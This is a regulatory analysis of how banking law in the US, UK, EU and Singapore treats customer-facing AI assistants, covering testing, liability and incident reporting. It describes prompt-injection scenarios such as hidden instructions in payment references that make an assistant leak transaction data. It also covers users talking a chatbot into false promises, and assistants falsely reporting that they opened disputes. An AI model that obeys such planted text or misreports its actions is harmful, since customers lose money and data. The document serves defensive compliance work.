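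In the US, the official commentary on Regulation B also fairly clearly covers the earlier example of a customer who only asks about a car loan. Under the commentary, a lender treats an enquiry as an application if it evaluates information about the customer, decides to decline the request and tells the customer so. An assistant that reads six months of her transactions and replies "you wouldn't qualify" has arguably done all of this. The bank would then owe her a notice, but its loan system may have no record of a refusal.

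Regulation B also bans statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or age. Suppose a customer on maternity leave asks about a mortgage, and the assistant replies that the bank rarely lends to new mothers. The bank may have no such policy, but the customer can't know that and may never apply. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed narrowing the ban to statements suggesting that the lender would refuse people, or offer them worse terms, because of a protected characteristic. The assistant's reply would probably violate both the current rule and the proposed one.

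A bank can check for this problem by sending the same question with one detail changed, such as the customer's sex or age, and comparing the answers. The bank needs to repeat each version many times, because the assistant's wording varies even when the question stays the same. A red team that only tries to break the assistant could miss the problem, because it can appear in answers to honest questions.

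### Who enforces the US rules

The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance*, from June 2023, reviews customers' complaints about chatbots. It reports that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots and that about 37% of the population had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022. Some customers described "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeated unhelpful answers and offered no way to reach a person. One said that a bank's chat service had promised to open a dispute, but no dispute appeared.

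The complaints show that these problems happened but not how common they were. It is also unclear whether the agents in the dispute complaint were people or software. At the time, much of the industry used chatbots that followed menus or keywords, so a customer who used the wrong phrase might not get help. Language models are much better at understanding different phrasings, but they have brought new problems, such as false reports of what they have done. The CFPB stated that its report imposed no obligations, so banks are bound by the laws it discusses and not by the report itself.

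The CFPB has since narrowed its enforcement. In an internal memo in April 2025, it told staff to halve the number of examinations, leave more work to the states and concentrate on identifiable victims with measurable losses. That standard would probably cover 5,000 customers who each lost $42 because an assistant failed to register their disputes, but it might not cover frustration with a chatbot. The federal banking agencies enforce these consumer laws at the smaller banks that the CFPB doesn't supervise.

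State attorneys general can also sue under state consumer laws, although federal law shields national banks from some state rules. In early 2026, New York extended its general consumer law to cover unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general federal consumer agency, has no authority over banks but can act against companies that sell them chatbots.

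The closest well-known cases concern other kinds of automation:

- **Bank of America, 2022.** The CFPB and the OCC fined the bank a total of $225 million over its handling of prepaid cards for unemployment benefits. The CFPB found that the bank had used a faulty automated fraud filter in place of reasonable investigations of customers' error claims.
- **DoNotPay, 2025.** The FTC made this company pay $193,000 over its claims to offer a "robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer.
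- **Earnest, 2025.** This student lender paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that it had not tested its automated lending models for unfair discrimination and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal.

None of these three cases concerns what a bank's assistant told a customer. The Bank of America case is the most relevant, because an assistant that dismisses error claims would create the same problem. The DoNotPay case shows one way advance testing can become legally necessary. A company needs evidence for its advertising claims before it makes them, so a vendor that advertises its assistant as "95% accurate on banking questions" should already have the test results.

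### The UK's Consumer Duty

The UK has a broader rule, the FCA's Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. Customers must also be able to understand what a firm tells them and get the support they need. The Duty is binding. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to pay compensation.

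Where appropriate, the Duty requires a firm to test its communications before sending them to customers and monitor their effects. When the firm deals with a customer one to one, it must also, where appropriate, adapt what it says and check that the customer understands. The FCA wrote these rules with letters, web pages and conversations with employees in mind. A bank can show a fee notice to 200 customers and ask them what it means, but it can't do that with replies the assistant hasn't generated yet. A reasonable equivalent would be to test a wide sample of the assistant's replies before launch and keep checking the replies it gives customers afterwards.

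Such tests are meant to find out whether honest customers understand and benefit from the answers, so they might not include attacks. The duty to avoid foreseeable harm is broader and probably covers harm from the kinds of attack that Positive Security and Blue41 published.

Small studies using mystery shoppers can miss serious errors that occur rarely. In 2025 the Lending Standards Board, a UK industry standards body, had 190 mystery shoppers try the webchats of ten financial firms, according to Credit Connect's *Financial services providers' webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025). Their experiences differed considerably between firms, and between chats run by AI tools and by people. But the study averaged only 19 shoppers per firm. If a chat gave a seriously wrong answer in one conversation out of 50, a sample of 19 would miss the problem about 68% of the time. A bank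 can cheaply run thousands of simulated conversations to look for rare errors, and use mystery shoppers to find out how real people react.

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 can also make an assistant's statements binding. Under the Act, a service contract includes what the business tells the consumer about the service, if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to sign up or when making a later decision about the service. If an assistant says that an account has no foreign-transaction fee and a customer opens it for that reason, the bank may have to honour the statement. It may not have to if the statement is corrected in the same conversation.

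### Information and regulated advice

An assistant can also break UK rules with an accurate, clear answer. A firm needs the FCA's permission to give regulated investment advice, and it usually has to establish that a personal recommendation suits the customer. Since April 2026, firms with the right permission can also offer *targeted support*, which means suggesting something suitable for a group of customers in similar circumstances without fully assessing each one.

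| What the assistant says | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- |
| "You can put up to £20,000 a year into ISAs, which are tax-free accounts" | Information |
| "Our other savings account pays more interest than yours" | Not investment advice, but it must be accurate and fair |
| "For customers with large cash savings and no investments, we suggest this fund" | Probably targeted support |
| "You should move your £15,000 into this fund" | Probably a personal recommendation, which is regulated advice |

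A customer can easily move the conversation toward advice by asking "What would *you* do with my money?" Instructing the assistant not to give advice doesn't protect the bank if it does so anyway, because the rule applies to what the customer receives. Access to accounts increases the risk, since a suggestion based on the customer's own balance looks much more personal than a general one.

The FCA's published view is that people who use general-purpose chatbots are not receiving regulated financial advice. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. A bank should not rely on the FCA's view in any case because, unlike the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, it is a regulated firm that offers its assistant specifically to talk about money and may sell the fund the assistant recommends.

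### The FCA's statements in 2026

The FCA has decided against writing separate rules for AI. Its FCA page on AI explains that it will rely on existing frameworks, including the Consumer Duty, and that this is the best way to support UK growth and competitiveness. The practical difficulty has been working out how general rules apply to particular systems. In 2026 the FCA published three documents that help with this, though none of them changes the Duty:

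- **6 July.** The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) is the result of a review into how AI could change the sector by 2030. It drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and found that one in five UK adults were open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. Its first recommendation is to secure and adapt the *regulatory perimeter*, the line between activities that need the FCA's permission and those that don't.
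- **19 October.** The collection of good and poor practice focuses on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, on governance and accountability, and on operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The law firm expects closer supervision and advises firms to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.
- **24 November.** The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services.

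The November document is the most relevant to assistants that act. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some products may need authorisation when they launch, and others may need it later as they change. A bank that adds a tool to its assistant should therefore check its regulatory permissions as well as the tool's security. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA also reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

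The Consumer Duty should stay as it is. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says to expect clarification of how the Duty applies to autonomous AI. It also says that the FCA will review the regulatory perimeter within three to six months of the report, so the outcome would come by early January 2027.

Enforcement may come sooner than new rules. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers predict a crackdown after the FCA detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies. These lawyers advise firms on such risks, and the figure covers AI of all kinds. The FCA also helps firms test AI through AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, but banks don't have to take part.

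### Knowing it is a machine and reaching a person

Two EU rules from 2026 apply to a bank's assistant even if all its answers are correct. Since 2 August, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of systems that talk directly to people to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. The postponement of the Act's high-risk duties did not cover this one. The only general exception for an ordinary business is when the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

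A bank that offers an assistant under its own name will often count as the provider, so it can't assume that its vendor is responsible for telling customers they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. A line above the chat box would normally be enough in an app. A phone assistant with a natural voice needs to say it aloud, because callers may not guess. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

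EU Directive 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, gives consumers a right to human help when a bank uses online tools such as a chatbot. They can use this right before signing a contract, but afterwards only "in justified cases", which the directive does not define. EU countries had to apply these rules from 19 June 2026. Because this is a directive, the exact duty depends on each country's law, and some products, such as consumer loans, have their own EU rules on explanations.

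Suppose a customer in Spain is choosing a savings account at 11 p.m. and writes "I'd rather talk to someone". If the assistant replies three times that it can answer any question she has and never offers an employee, the bank has probably denied her the right. The directive doesn't require an answer within minutes, so the assistant could arrange a call for the next morning. The bank can easily test the assistant by asking for a person in many ways, including indirect ones such as "this isn't helping", and checking that every request reaches the staff queue.

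Neither rule gives much protection against hostile users. Hidden text in an invoice is just as effective against a customer who knows that the assistant is a machine. The US has no general federal equivalent to Article 50, though some states, including Maine and Utah, have their own rules on telling consumers about chatbots.

### Why the rules look at results

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for employees, letters and forms. A bank could approve a letter before posting it, and it trained its staff instead of testing every sentence they might say. Rules that specify results also continue to work when technology changes, as Regulation E has. They let a bank choose its methods, so a small bank can send every dispute to an employee and skip an expensive testing programme.

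However, such rules often take effect only after a customer has lost something, and only if somebody notices. Suppose customers report 20,000 errors a year through an assistant that recognises 98% of them. That would be an excellent score in most tests, but the bank would still miss 400 reports, each of which may be a violation. If one in ten of those customers complains, the bank receives about three complaints a month, which staff could easily take for isolated mistakes.

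A good test result doesn't excuse a bad outcome, and a bank rarely faces a penalty for not testing if nothing goes wrong. Testing matters mainly because it prevents violations and can show that the bank was careful. That evidence matters most where liability depends on whether the bank took care, as in negligent misrepresentation and the defence to a Regulation E claim. It matters less in a deception case, where a bank can be liable despite taking precautions, although a regulator may treat a careful bank more leniently.

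### Promises obtained by manipulation

A customer who manipulated the assistant usually can't rely on what it said. In *Moffatt*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the customer's reliance reasonable because he had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Someone who tells the assistant to ignore its rules and approve a £5,000 "goodwill payment" should know that the bank hasn't agreed to it, and has probably lost nothing by believing the promise.

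Contract law leads to a similar result. In 2003 a Singapore website accidentally offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The courts refused to enforce the sales because the buyers knew the price was a mistake. In December 2023 a user instructed a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything and call each offer legally binding, then got it to "agree" to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealer did not honour the offer and no court ruled on it, but the same reasoning would probably have applied.

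A customer can be persistent without manipulating the assistant. Someone who keeps asking for £900 back for a cancelled holiday may be telling the truth and believe the assistant when it finally promises a refund. If she then lets the deadline for her travel insurance claim pass, she has relied on the promise and lost money. Her case would be fairly strong, even though a red team would record the same conversation as a successful attack. The bank needs the full log to tell a persistent customer from a manipulative one, because the final promise may look identical in both cases.

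Consumer Compliance Outlook explains that when a US customer claims a payment was unauthorised, the bank must prove that it was authorised. Once the bank has told the customer that a provisional credit is final, it generally can't reverse the credit, even if it later learns that the customer authorised the payment. An assistant that writes "your refund is now permanent" too early could therefore prevent the bank from recovering the money. A bank could reasonably allow only its dispute system to send that message, and only after an employee has closed the case.

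A third party may also manipulate the assistant. For example, hidden text in an invoice could make it give a customer a fraudster's phone number. That customer would have done nothing wrong and would have good reason to trust a reply in the bank's own app. On the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the outcome would then depend on whether the bank took reasonable care, which it would struggle to show if it had never tested the assistant against such an attack.

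## Testing security and reporting incidents

EU law and New York's cybersecurity regulation require most of the banks they cover to test their computer systems at least once a year. The largest EU banks must also undergo a realistic simulated attack about every three years. Neither kind of test has to include a conversation with the bank's assistant, so a bank can do well in both even if customers can easily talk the assistant into giving them a refund they aren't owed. Under the incident-reporting rules, a bank may have to report that an impostor heard a single customer's balance, but not that its assistant misled thousands of customers about a fee.

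### Three kinds of security test

In a *penetration test*, hired testers look for software flaws that would let an intruder in. For example, they might change the account number in a request from the bank's app and see whether the server returns someone else's transactions. In a *threat-led penetration test*, testers spend weeks attacking the bank's live systems as a real attacker would, and the staff who defend those systems usually don't know about the test. A conversational red team tests the assistant by talking to it or planting text for it to read.

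| | Penetration test | Threat-led penetration test | Conversational red team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Software, networks and logins | The people, processes and live systems behind important services | What the assistant says and does |
| Method | Scanning tools and manual attempts to exploit flaws | A secret attack based on intelligence about real attackers | Many conversations and planted documents, with varied wording |
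| Good result | No serious flaw remains unfixed | No pass mark; the bank learns how well it prevents, detects and handles an attack | The attack success rate stays below a limit set in advance for each kind of harm |
| Repeatability | High, because the same request usually gets the same response | Low, because each test is tailored to one bank | Statistical, because the same words may work once in 20 tries |

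Suppose a bank's assistant can refund disputed card payments of up to €25. Penetration testers find no way to bypass the login and confirm that the refund tool rejects other customers' payments. Then a customer buys a €24 T-shirt, receives it, tells the assistant it never arrived and gets the money back. The testers have no flaw to report, because an authorised user made a request that the software was designed to permit.

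A threat-led test could easily miss the problem too. Its testers might imitate a criminal gang that wants to take over the bank's payment system. The gang's easiest route is probably a phishing email to an employee, and €25 refunds wouldn't further its goal, so the testers may never open the chat.

Adding a few hostile prompts to an ordinary penetration test wouldn't show that a chatbot is secure, because an attack that fails a handful of times may still work on a later attempt. Most software flaws are easier to confirm, because a request that exposes another customer's account once will usually do so again when repeated.

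A red team that only talks to the assistant won't find an unpatched server. Positive Security needed skill in both prompting and conventional security testing to find a flaw in which the assistant repeated hostile code and the chat window then ran it.

### Yearly tests and simulated attacks under DORA

DORA requires banks to have a programme for testing their systems. Only microenterprises (very small firms) may take a looser, risk-based approach, according to AFM, the Dutch conduct supervisor. At least once a year, a bank must carry out "appropriate tests" on every ICT system that supports a critical or important function, according to the text reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*. DORA's stronger contract terms apply to the same category, which would probably include an assistant that sends payments but rarely one that only explains fees.

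The bank chooses the tests. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial supervisor, lists vulnerability scans, source code reviews, scenario-based tests and penetration tests as examples. Conversational red-teaming could count as a scenario-based test. A bank could instead scan the assistant's servers, review its code and argue that it has complied. A supervisor could object that these tests are not appropriate for a system whose main weakness is that users can manipulate it through conversation. The supervisor would have the better argument, but DORA doesn't make this explicit.

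Whichever tests the bank chooses, the testers must be independent, though they can be employees. The bank must rank and fix the weaknesses they find.

Only selected firms must undergo threat-led tests, normally at least every three years. The *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), from the European Central Bank (ECB), explains how this works for the significant banks the ECB supervises. The duty covers banks that authorities have designated as systemically important, and the ECB can add or remove banks or change how often they are tested. The guide is not binding, but DORA and its technical standards are.

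First, an outside company studies who might attack the bank and how. Red-team testers turn its findings into attack scenarios and carry them out on live systems for at least 12 weeks. A small control team inside the bank manages the test, and the defenders (the *blue team*) do not know about it. A test manager appointed by the authority checks that the bank follows the rules.

After the test, the authority issues an attestation if the test met the legal requirements, even if the attackers got in. The European Central Bank says the test aims to help the bank learn about its strengths and weaknesses. A bank therefore misuses the attestation if it cites it as proof that its assistant is safe, even if the test covered the assistant.

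An assistant can be in scope if it supports one of the functions the bank is testing, and its supplier may have to take part. But the bank's management body approves the scope, and the scenarios depend on intelligence about likely attackers. The three-year interval between tests is also too long for an assistant whose model may change several times a year.

### CBEST in the United Kingdom

The UK's equivalent is CBEST, which the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA have used since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets no fixed interval between tests. A bank undergoes a test when regulators request one, either as part of regular supervision or after an incident, or when the bank asks for one and regulators agree. The guide is a framework, not a rule, but a large bank is unlikely to refuse a request from its supervisors.

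The bank hires one accredited company to research the threats and another to carry out the attack. The test's scope has to represent the bank's *important business services*, such as making payments. An assistant is in scope if one of those services depends on it and the bank and its regulators choose to include it. As in the EU, regulators use the results to judge the bank's defences and follow up on its repairs.

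The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises the findings of 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The most frequent attack scenarios involved compromised suppliers, tricked staff and malicious insiders. Testers also exploited helpdesks that did little or nothing to check who was asking for help. CBEST can therefore reveal that an attacker can persuade bank staff to grant access. If a bank replaced such a helpdesk with an AI assistant and kept the same weak checks, testers could try the same trick on it. But because an attacker needs to succeed only once, testers would have little reason to measure how often the trick works.

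A newer scheme, STAR-FS, extends this kind of test to a wider range of firms. The Bank of England encourages firms to use it.

### New York's cybersecurity regulation

New York's Part 500 regulation comes closest to requiring a conversational test, although it never mentions one. It covers firms licensed or chartered under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. These include state-chartered banks and New York branches of foreign banks, but not national banks, which the OCC charters.

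The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) requires these firms to run penetration tests at least once a year, from both inside and outside their systems. The tester can be an employee or an outsider but must be qualified. Firms with fewer than 20 staff, less than $7.5 million in yearly revenue or less than $15 million in assets are exempt, but very few banks are that small.

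An assistant fits the regulation's broad definition of an information system. The regulation defines penetration testing as an attempt to "circumvent or defeat the security features" of a system. If a phone assistant checks identity by asking questions, that check is a security feature, and talking past it fits the definition. A false dispute, such as a lie about a T-shirt, defeats no security feature, so a bank could reasonably leave false disputes out of the yearly test.

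The duty to look for weaknesses after a change may matter more. According to Justia's *Section 500.5*, a bank must run automated scans, and manually review systems that the scans don't cover, "promptly after any material system changes". A scanner looks for known software flaws and can't detect whether a new language model is easier to manipulate, so a bank that replaces the model in an account-reading assistant would be wise to have someone attack the new version by hand. This is an inference from the text, and a bank could argue that "systems not covered" means equipment that a scanner can't reach.

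The regulation also requires multi-factor authentication for "any individual" accessing the bank's systems, with at least two types of proof, such as something the person knows and something they have. If this includes customers, as the wording suggests, a phone assistant can't verify a caller by name and date of birth alone, because both are things a person knows. The bank's security chief can approve an equally secure alternative in writing.

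Every year by 15 April, the bank must either certify that it materially complied in the previous year or admit that it did not. Its highest-ranking executive and its security chief both sign. The bank must keep the supporting records for five years, so the penetration test report should state whether the test covered the assistant.

New York has also published guidance on AI, but it adds no new duties. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter on Cybersecurity* (2024) explains that the first letter, from October 2024, covered both criminals' use of AI and risks from firms' own AI. Firms should update their risk assessments to cover their AI and watch for unusual activity from it. An obvious sign in a bank assistant would be a sudden rise in refunds or failed identity checks.

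Two more letters, issued in May 2026, are mainly about defending against attackers who use advanced AI to find and exploit software flaws quickly, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). The recommendations include faster repairs, better logs and closer work with suppliers. Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask how firms weighed this advice. Following it would not necessarily stop users from deceiving a bank's assistant with false stories.

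### AI agents that customers send to the bank

The user chatting with a bank's assistant may also be another company's software. A customer can give an AI agent their bank password and tell it to move spare cash to a better savings account. The agent might do this through the bank's ordinary screens or by chatting with the assistant.

Several large US financial companies restricted such agents in October 2026. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reported these policies:

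- **Citi** does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions there. Customers can still give some data-sharing services read-only access.
- **Bank of America** is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account.
- **JPMorgan Chase** is keeping outside agents out until it has built its own tools to protect customers.

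Morgan Stanley and the brokerage Charles Schwab have also blocked agents, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Axios reported that some agents tried to take actions their users had not requested. But a person familiar with Morgan Stanley said the bank had seen no rogue agents, and Schwab's chief executive said the brokerage had not had to block many.

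Besides security, banks have a financial reason to keep agents out, because agents could move customers' idle cash out of accounts that pay almost no interest. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo about $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. The liability problem is real, but banks would still have this financial reason if it were solved.

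Supervisors have said little in public. Albu reported that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, while the Federal Reserve declined to comment. Officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an agent and who pays when something goes wrong. Ofonagoro (2026) also reported in October, in *Banks Are Embracing AI*, that US and European banking regulators were scrutinising AI agents.

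Existing US law may leave the customer with the loss. Under Regulation E, a customer who gives someone the means to access an account is generally responsible for that person's transfers, even unwanted ones, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. A banking industry source quoted by Dunya News took a similar view of customers who share their passwords with AI agents. It is less clear who bears the loss if a fraudster takes control of the agent through hidden text on a web page, since the customer never gave the fraudster access.

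EU and UK banks can't simply copy these bans, because payments law there gives licensed companies a right to access payment accounts with the customer's consent. An agent could work through one of these companies.

Blocking agents at login also doesn't keep them away from the bank's assistant, because a dishonest customer can log in personally and have an agent write the messages. Suppose a false story succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. An agent that makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the bank allows only five attempts, the chance falls to about 2.5%. Limiting repeated claims is therefore more useful than detecting whether a person or a program wrote them. Testers should check that the limit still applies when the customer opens a new chat or switches to the phone.

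### Reporting deadlines

Once an attack succeeds, the bank may have to tell several authorities, each with its own deadline:

| Rule | What the bank has to report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US 36-hour rule | A computer-security incident that materially disrupts important operations or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that it has happened |
| New York's Part 500 | An incident that another authority must hear about, that is likely to do material harm to operations, or that involves ransomware in a material part of its systems | 72 hours after the bank determines that it has happened |
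| DORA | A major ICT-related incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the latest update |
| GDPR and UK GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the bank becomes aware of it, where feasible |
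| AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Usually 15 days after the provider becomes aware of it, and sooner for the gravest cases |
| Singapore's technology risk notice | An incident with a severe and widespread effect on operations or a material effect on customer service | 1 hour after discovery; a report on the cause within 14 days |

UK banks must also tell the FCA and the PRA anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

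The 36-hour rule applies to banks of all sizes, including community banks, according to the OCC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021). The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) sets two conditions. The incident must actually harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. It must also disrupt or degrade something important, such as the bank's ability to serve a material portion of its customers, or be reasonably likely to do so. A leak that leaves everything running meets the first condition but usually not the second. According to JD Supra, the rule applies based on the effect on systems, not on whether someone obtained personal information.

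The same rule requires suppliers to warn affected banks about incidents that materially disrupt their service, or are likely to, for four hours or more. It does not require a chatbot vendor to report a leak it discovers while the chat is working normally. Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes data for a bank must tell the bank about any personal data breach without undue delay. A US bank needs to put a similar duty in its contract with the vendor.

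Under DORA, banks must classify incidents by criteria that include the number of customers affected, the duration, the geographical spread and the data lost, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. Under the detailed standards, an incident that affects critical services is major if it involves malicious, unauthorised access that could lead to data loss, or if it crosses at least two thresholds. The thresholds include affecting more than 10% of the service's customers, lasting more than 24 hours, affecting at least two EU countries, and costing more than €100,000.

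In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's rules on reporting data breaches. The proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notice to authorities only when the risk to people is high.

A weakness that a red team finds on a test copy with invented customers is not an incident under any of these rules. The bank should still check its logs, because a real attacker may have found the weakness first.

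### Three events and who has to hear about them

Suppose three things go wrong with a bank's assistant. First, a man phones, passes as his former wife and hears her balance. Second, a fraudster sends small payments with a hidden instruction in the reference. The instruction makes the assistant add a link that sends the customer's name, account number and recent transactions to the fraudster's website, and customers tap the link in 5,000 sessions. Third, the assistant tells customers for a month that transfers abroad are free, although the bank charges €15.

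The likely answers, for a bank to which each rule applies, are:

| Rule | One impostor hears a balance | Hidden instruction exposes 5,000 sessions | Wrong fee advice for a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US 36-hour rule | No | Probably not, unless it also disrupts service | No |
| New York's Part 500 | Only if another authority must be told | Probably | No |
| DORA | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
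| GDPR and UK GDPR | Usually | Yes | No |
| AI Act | No | No | No |
| UK duty to inform the FCA and PRA | Probably not | Yes | Probably, if many customers lost money |

The impostor case is the smallest event, but it is usually reportable under the GDPR because the assistant disclosed personal data to the wrong person. The bank can avoid notifying the privacy authority only if harm to the customer is unlikely, which is hard to argue when the person impersonating her was her former husband. In their guidelines, the EU's privacy authorities conclude that a bank that sends one customer's statement to another should notify the authority. If the risk to the customer is high, the bank must tell her too.

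If an impostor learns a customer's balance in a single call, banking supervisors will probably not hear about it. The 36-hour rule doesn't apply because one call disrupts nothing. Under separate US guidance, banks should tell their regulator about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, such as a name together with an account number, but a balance alone wouldn't qualify. DORA is less clear because the call could arguably count as malicious, unauthorised access to the bank's systems. However, that phrase more naturally means breaking into the systems themselves, and the broader reading would make every successful impersonation a major incident.

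**The hidden instruction.** Here the fraudster did manipulate the bank's system, and data left it. Under DORA, the access criterion alone probably makes this a major incident, and the thresholds could too. If the bank has customers in two EU countries and spends €25 on letters, new account numbers and extra staff for each of 5,000 affected customers, the incident costs €125,000 and crosses the thresholds for geographic spread and cost.

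Suppose the bank discovers the leak at 9 a.m. on Tuesday 8 December and classifies it as major at 3 p.m. Its first DORA notice is due by 7 p.m. that day. The bank must notify the privacy authority by 9 a.m. on Friday. If it sent the first DORA notice at 7 p.m. on Tuesday, the DORA update is due by 7 p.m. on Friday, and the final report is then due by 11 January. The bank probably also has to warn the 5,000 customers, since a fraudster who knows their recent payments can imitate the bank convincingly.

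A US bank with two million customers would reach a different result under the 36-hour rule, because the leak affected 0.25% of them and everyone could still use their accounts. But switching off the assistant may cause the disruption that the rule covers if customers have no other quick way to report stolen cards. The leak would still come under the guidance on sensitive information and possibly under state breach laws. If one of these requires the bank to notify an authority, New York's 72-hour deadline also applies.

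These deadlines help only if the bank notices the leak and understands it. In Positive Security's case, the bank at first underestimated the flaw. A similar mistake during a real attack could delay the classification and the report.

If 8,000 customers each make one transfer because the assistant misstated the fee, they pay €120,000 in fees they didn't expect. Nobody broke in and no personal data leaked, so the US, New York and GDPR rules don't apply. The AI Act doesn't apply either, because an assistant that explains fees isn't a high-risk system.

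The error lasted more than 24 hours, and refunds would cost the bank more than €100,000. It would therefore cross two of DORA's thresholds, but only if it counts as an ICT-related incident. Such an incident must compromise the security of the bank's systems, and a model misreading a correct fee schedule probably doesn't. If someone had secretly altered the fee schedule in the assistant's index, the same wrong answers would probably result from a reportable incident. The bank therefore has to find the cause of the wrong answers before it can tell whether it has an incident to report.

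The UK's general duty is the most likely to cover an ordinary model error, because it extends to significant breaches of the FCA's rules, including the Consumer Duty. Elsewhere, the supervisor may learn about the wrong fee only from customers' complaints or at the next examination.

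## Judging which conversational failures the rules catch

The rules best cover failures in which an assistant exposes a customer's data. They are weaker on failures that mislead a customer, and they barely cover those that only show a fraudster how the bank's defences work. Few rules call for testing an assistant with hostile conversations before launch, but the US, the EU and the UK require banks to test the controls that protect customer data. In the US, the larger problem may be examiners' limited power to act on the weaknesses they find. Since 2 November 2026, two federal agencies have tied most of their formal criticism to the bank's own finances.

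### Four questions about each failure

The table shows whether the law forbids each outcome, and whether the bank must test for it, detect it and report it. The answers are for an assistant that can read accounts and act on them but doesn't assess anyone's credit.

"Yes" means a binding rule covers the failure, "partly" means a binding rule covers it only in some circumstances, and "expected" means only non-binding guidance covers it. In the UK, this is the PRA's guidance on model risk, which applies mostly to larger banks. In Singapore, it is mainly the new MAS guidelines, whose testing provisions start in October 2028. Courts have applied hardly any of these rules to a bank's assistant, so some answers are open to argument.

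| Failure | Is the outcome forbidden? | Must the bank test for it beforehand? | Must the bank detect it? | Must the bank report it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revealing the bank's confidential rules | All four: no, with narrow exceptions | EU: partly. UK, Singapore: expected. US: no | EU: partly. UK, Singapore: expected. US: no | All four: usually no |
| Giving an impostor account information or control | Singapore: yes. US, EU, UK: partly, if the checks were too weak | US, EU, UK: yes. Singapore: expected | US, EU, UK: partly. Singapore: expected | EU, UK: usually. US, Singapore: partly, depending on the data |
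| Giving false or forbidden advice or promises | All four: yes, if an honest customer is misled | UK: partly. Singapore: expected. US, EU: no | UK: yes. Singapore: expected. US, EU: no general duty | UK: partly, if the breach is significant. Others: usually no |
| Obeying hidden instructions | All four: partly, depending on what the assistant then does | US, EU, UK: yes, if customer data is at risk. Singapore: expected | EU: yes. US, UK: partly. Singapore: expected | EU, UK: usually, if personal data leaks. US, Singapore: partly |
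| Refusing and then helping | All four: only if the help itself is forbidden | UK, Singapore: expected in general terms. US, EU: no | UK, Singapore: expected in general terms. US, EU: no | All four: no, unless the help exposes personal data |

### Exposed data and misleading answers

Of the four, Singapore has the strictest rule against a bank revealing a customer's balance to an impostor. Its Banking Act forbids a bank to disclose customer information unless a listed exception applies, whereas the GDPR and the US security standards mainly require the bank to protect that information adequately. But Singapore covers most security testing in guidance, while the other three make regular tests compulsory.

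When an assistant obeys a hidden instruction, the rules that apply depend on what it then does, because no jurisdiction forbids obeying the instruction in itself. If the assistant leaks transactions, data protection law applies. If it sends €3,000 to a stranger, EU payments law will usually require the bank to refund the customer. If it only praises a bad investment, the problem falls under consumer protection. The bank's security team could fix all three by removing the same weakness, but different people at the bank would have to work out what to report, and to whom.

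Detection is a weak point for both kinds of attack. The US standards direct banks to consider monitoring for attacks on customer information systems, and DORA requires EU banks to have ways of detecting unusual activity. But an impostor who passes the identity check looks like an ordinary customer, so the bank may not notice the attack and therefore won't report it.

Money laundering is an exception. All four jurisdictions require banks to monitor for suspicious transactions and report them, whether the customer used an assistant, a branch or a form. This duty therefore covers transactions in which an assistant helps a money mule move stolen funds, which is useful because the agents in Pai and Xian's tests did worst against money mules.

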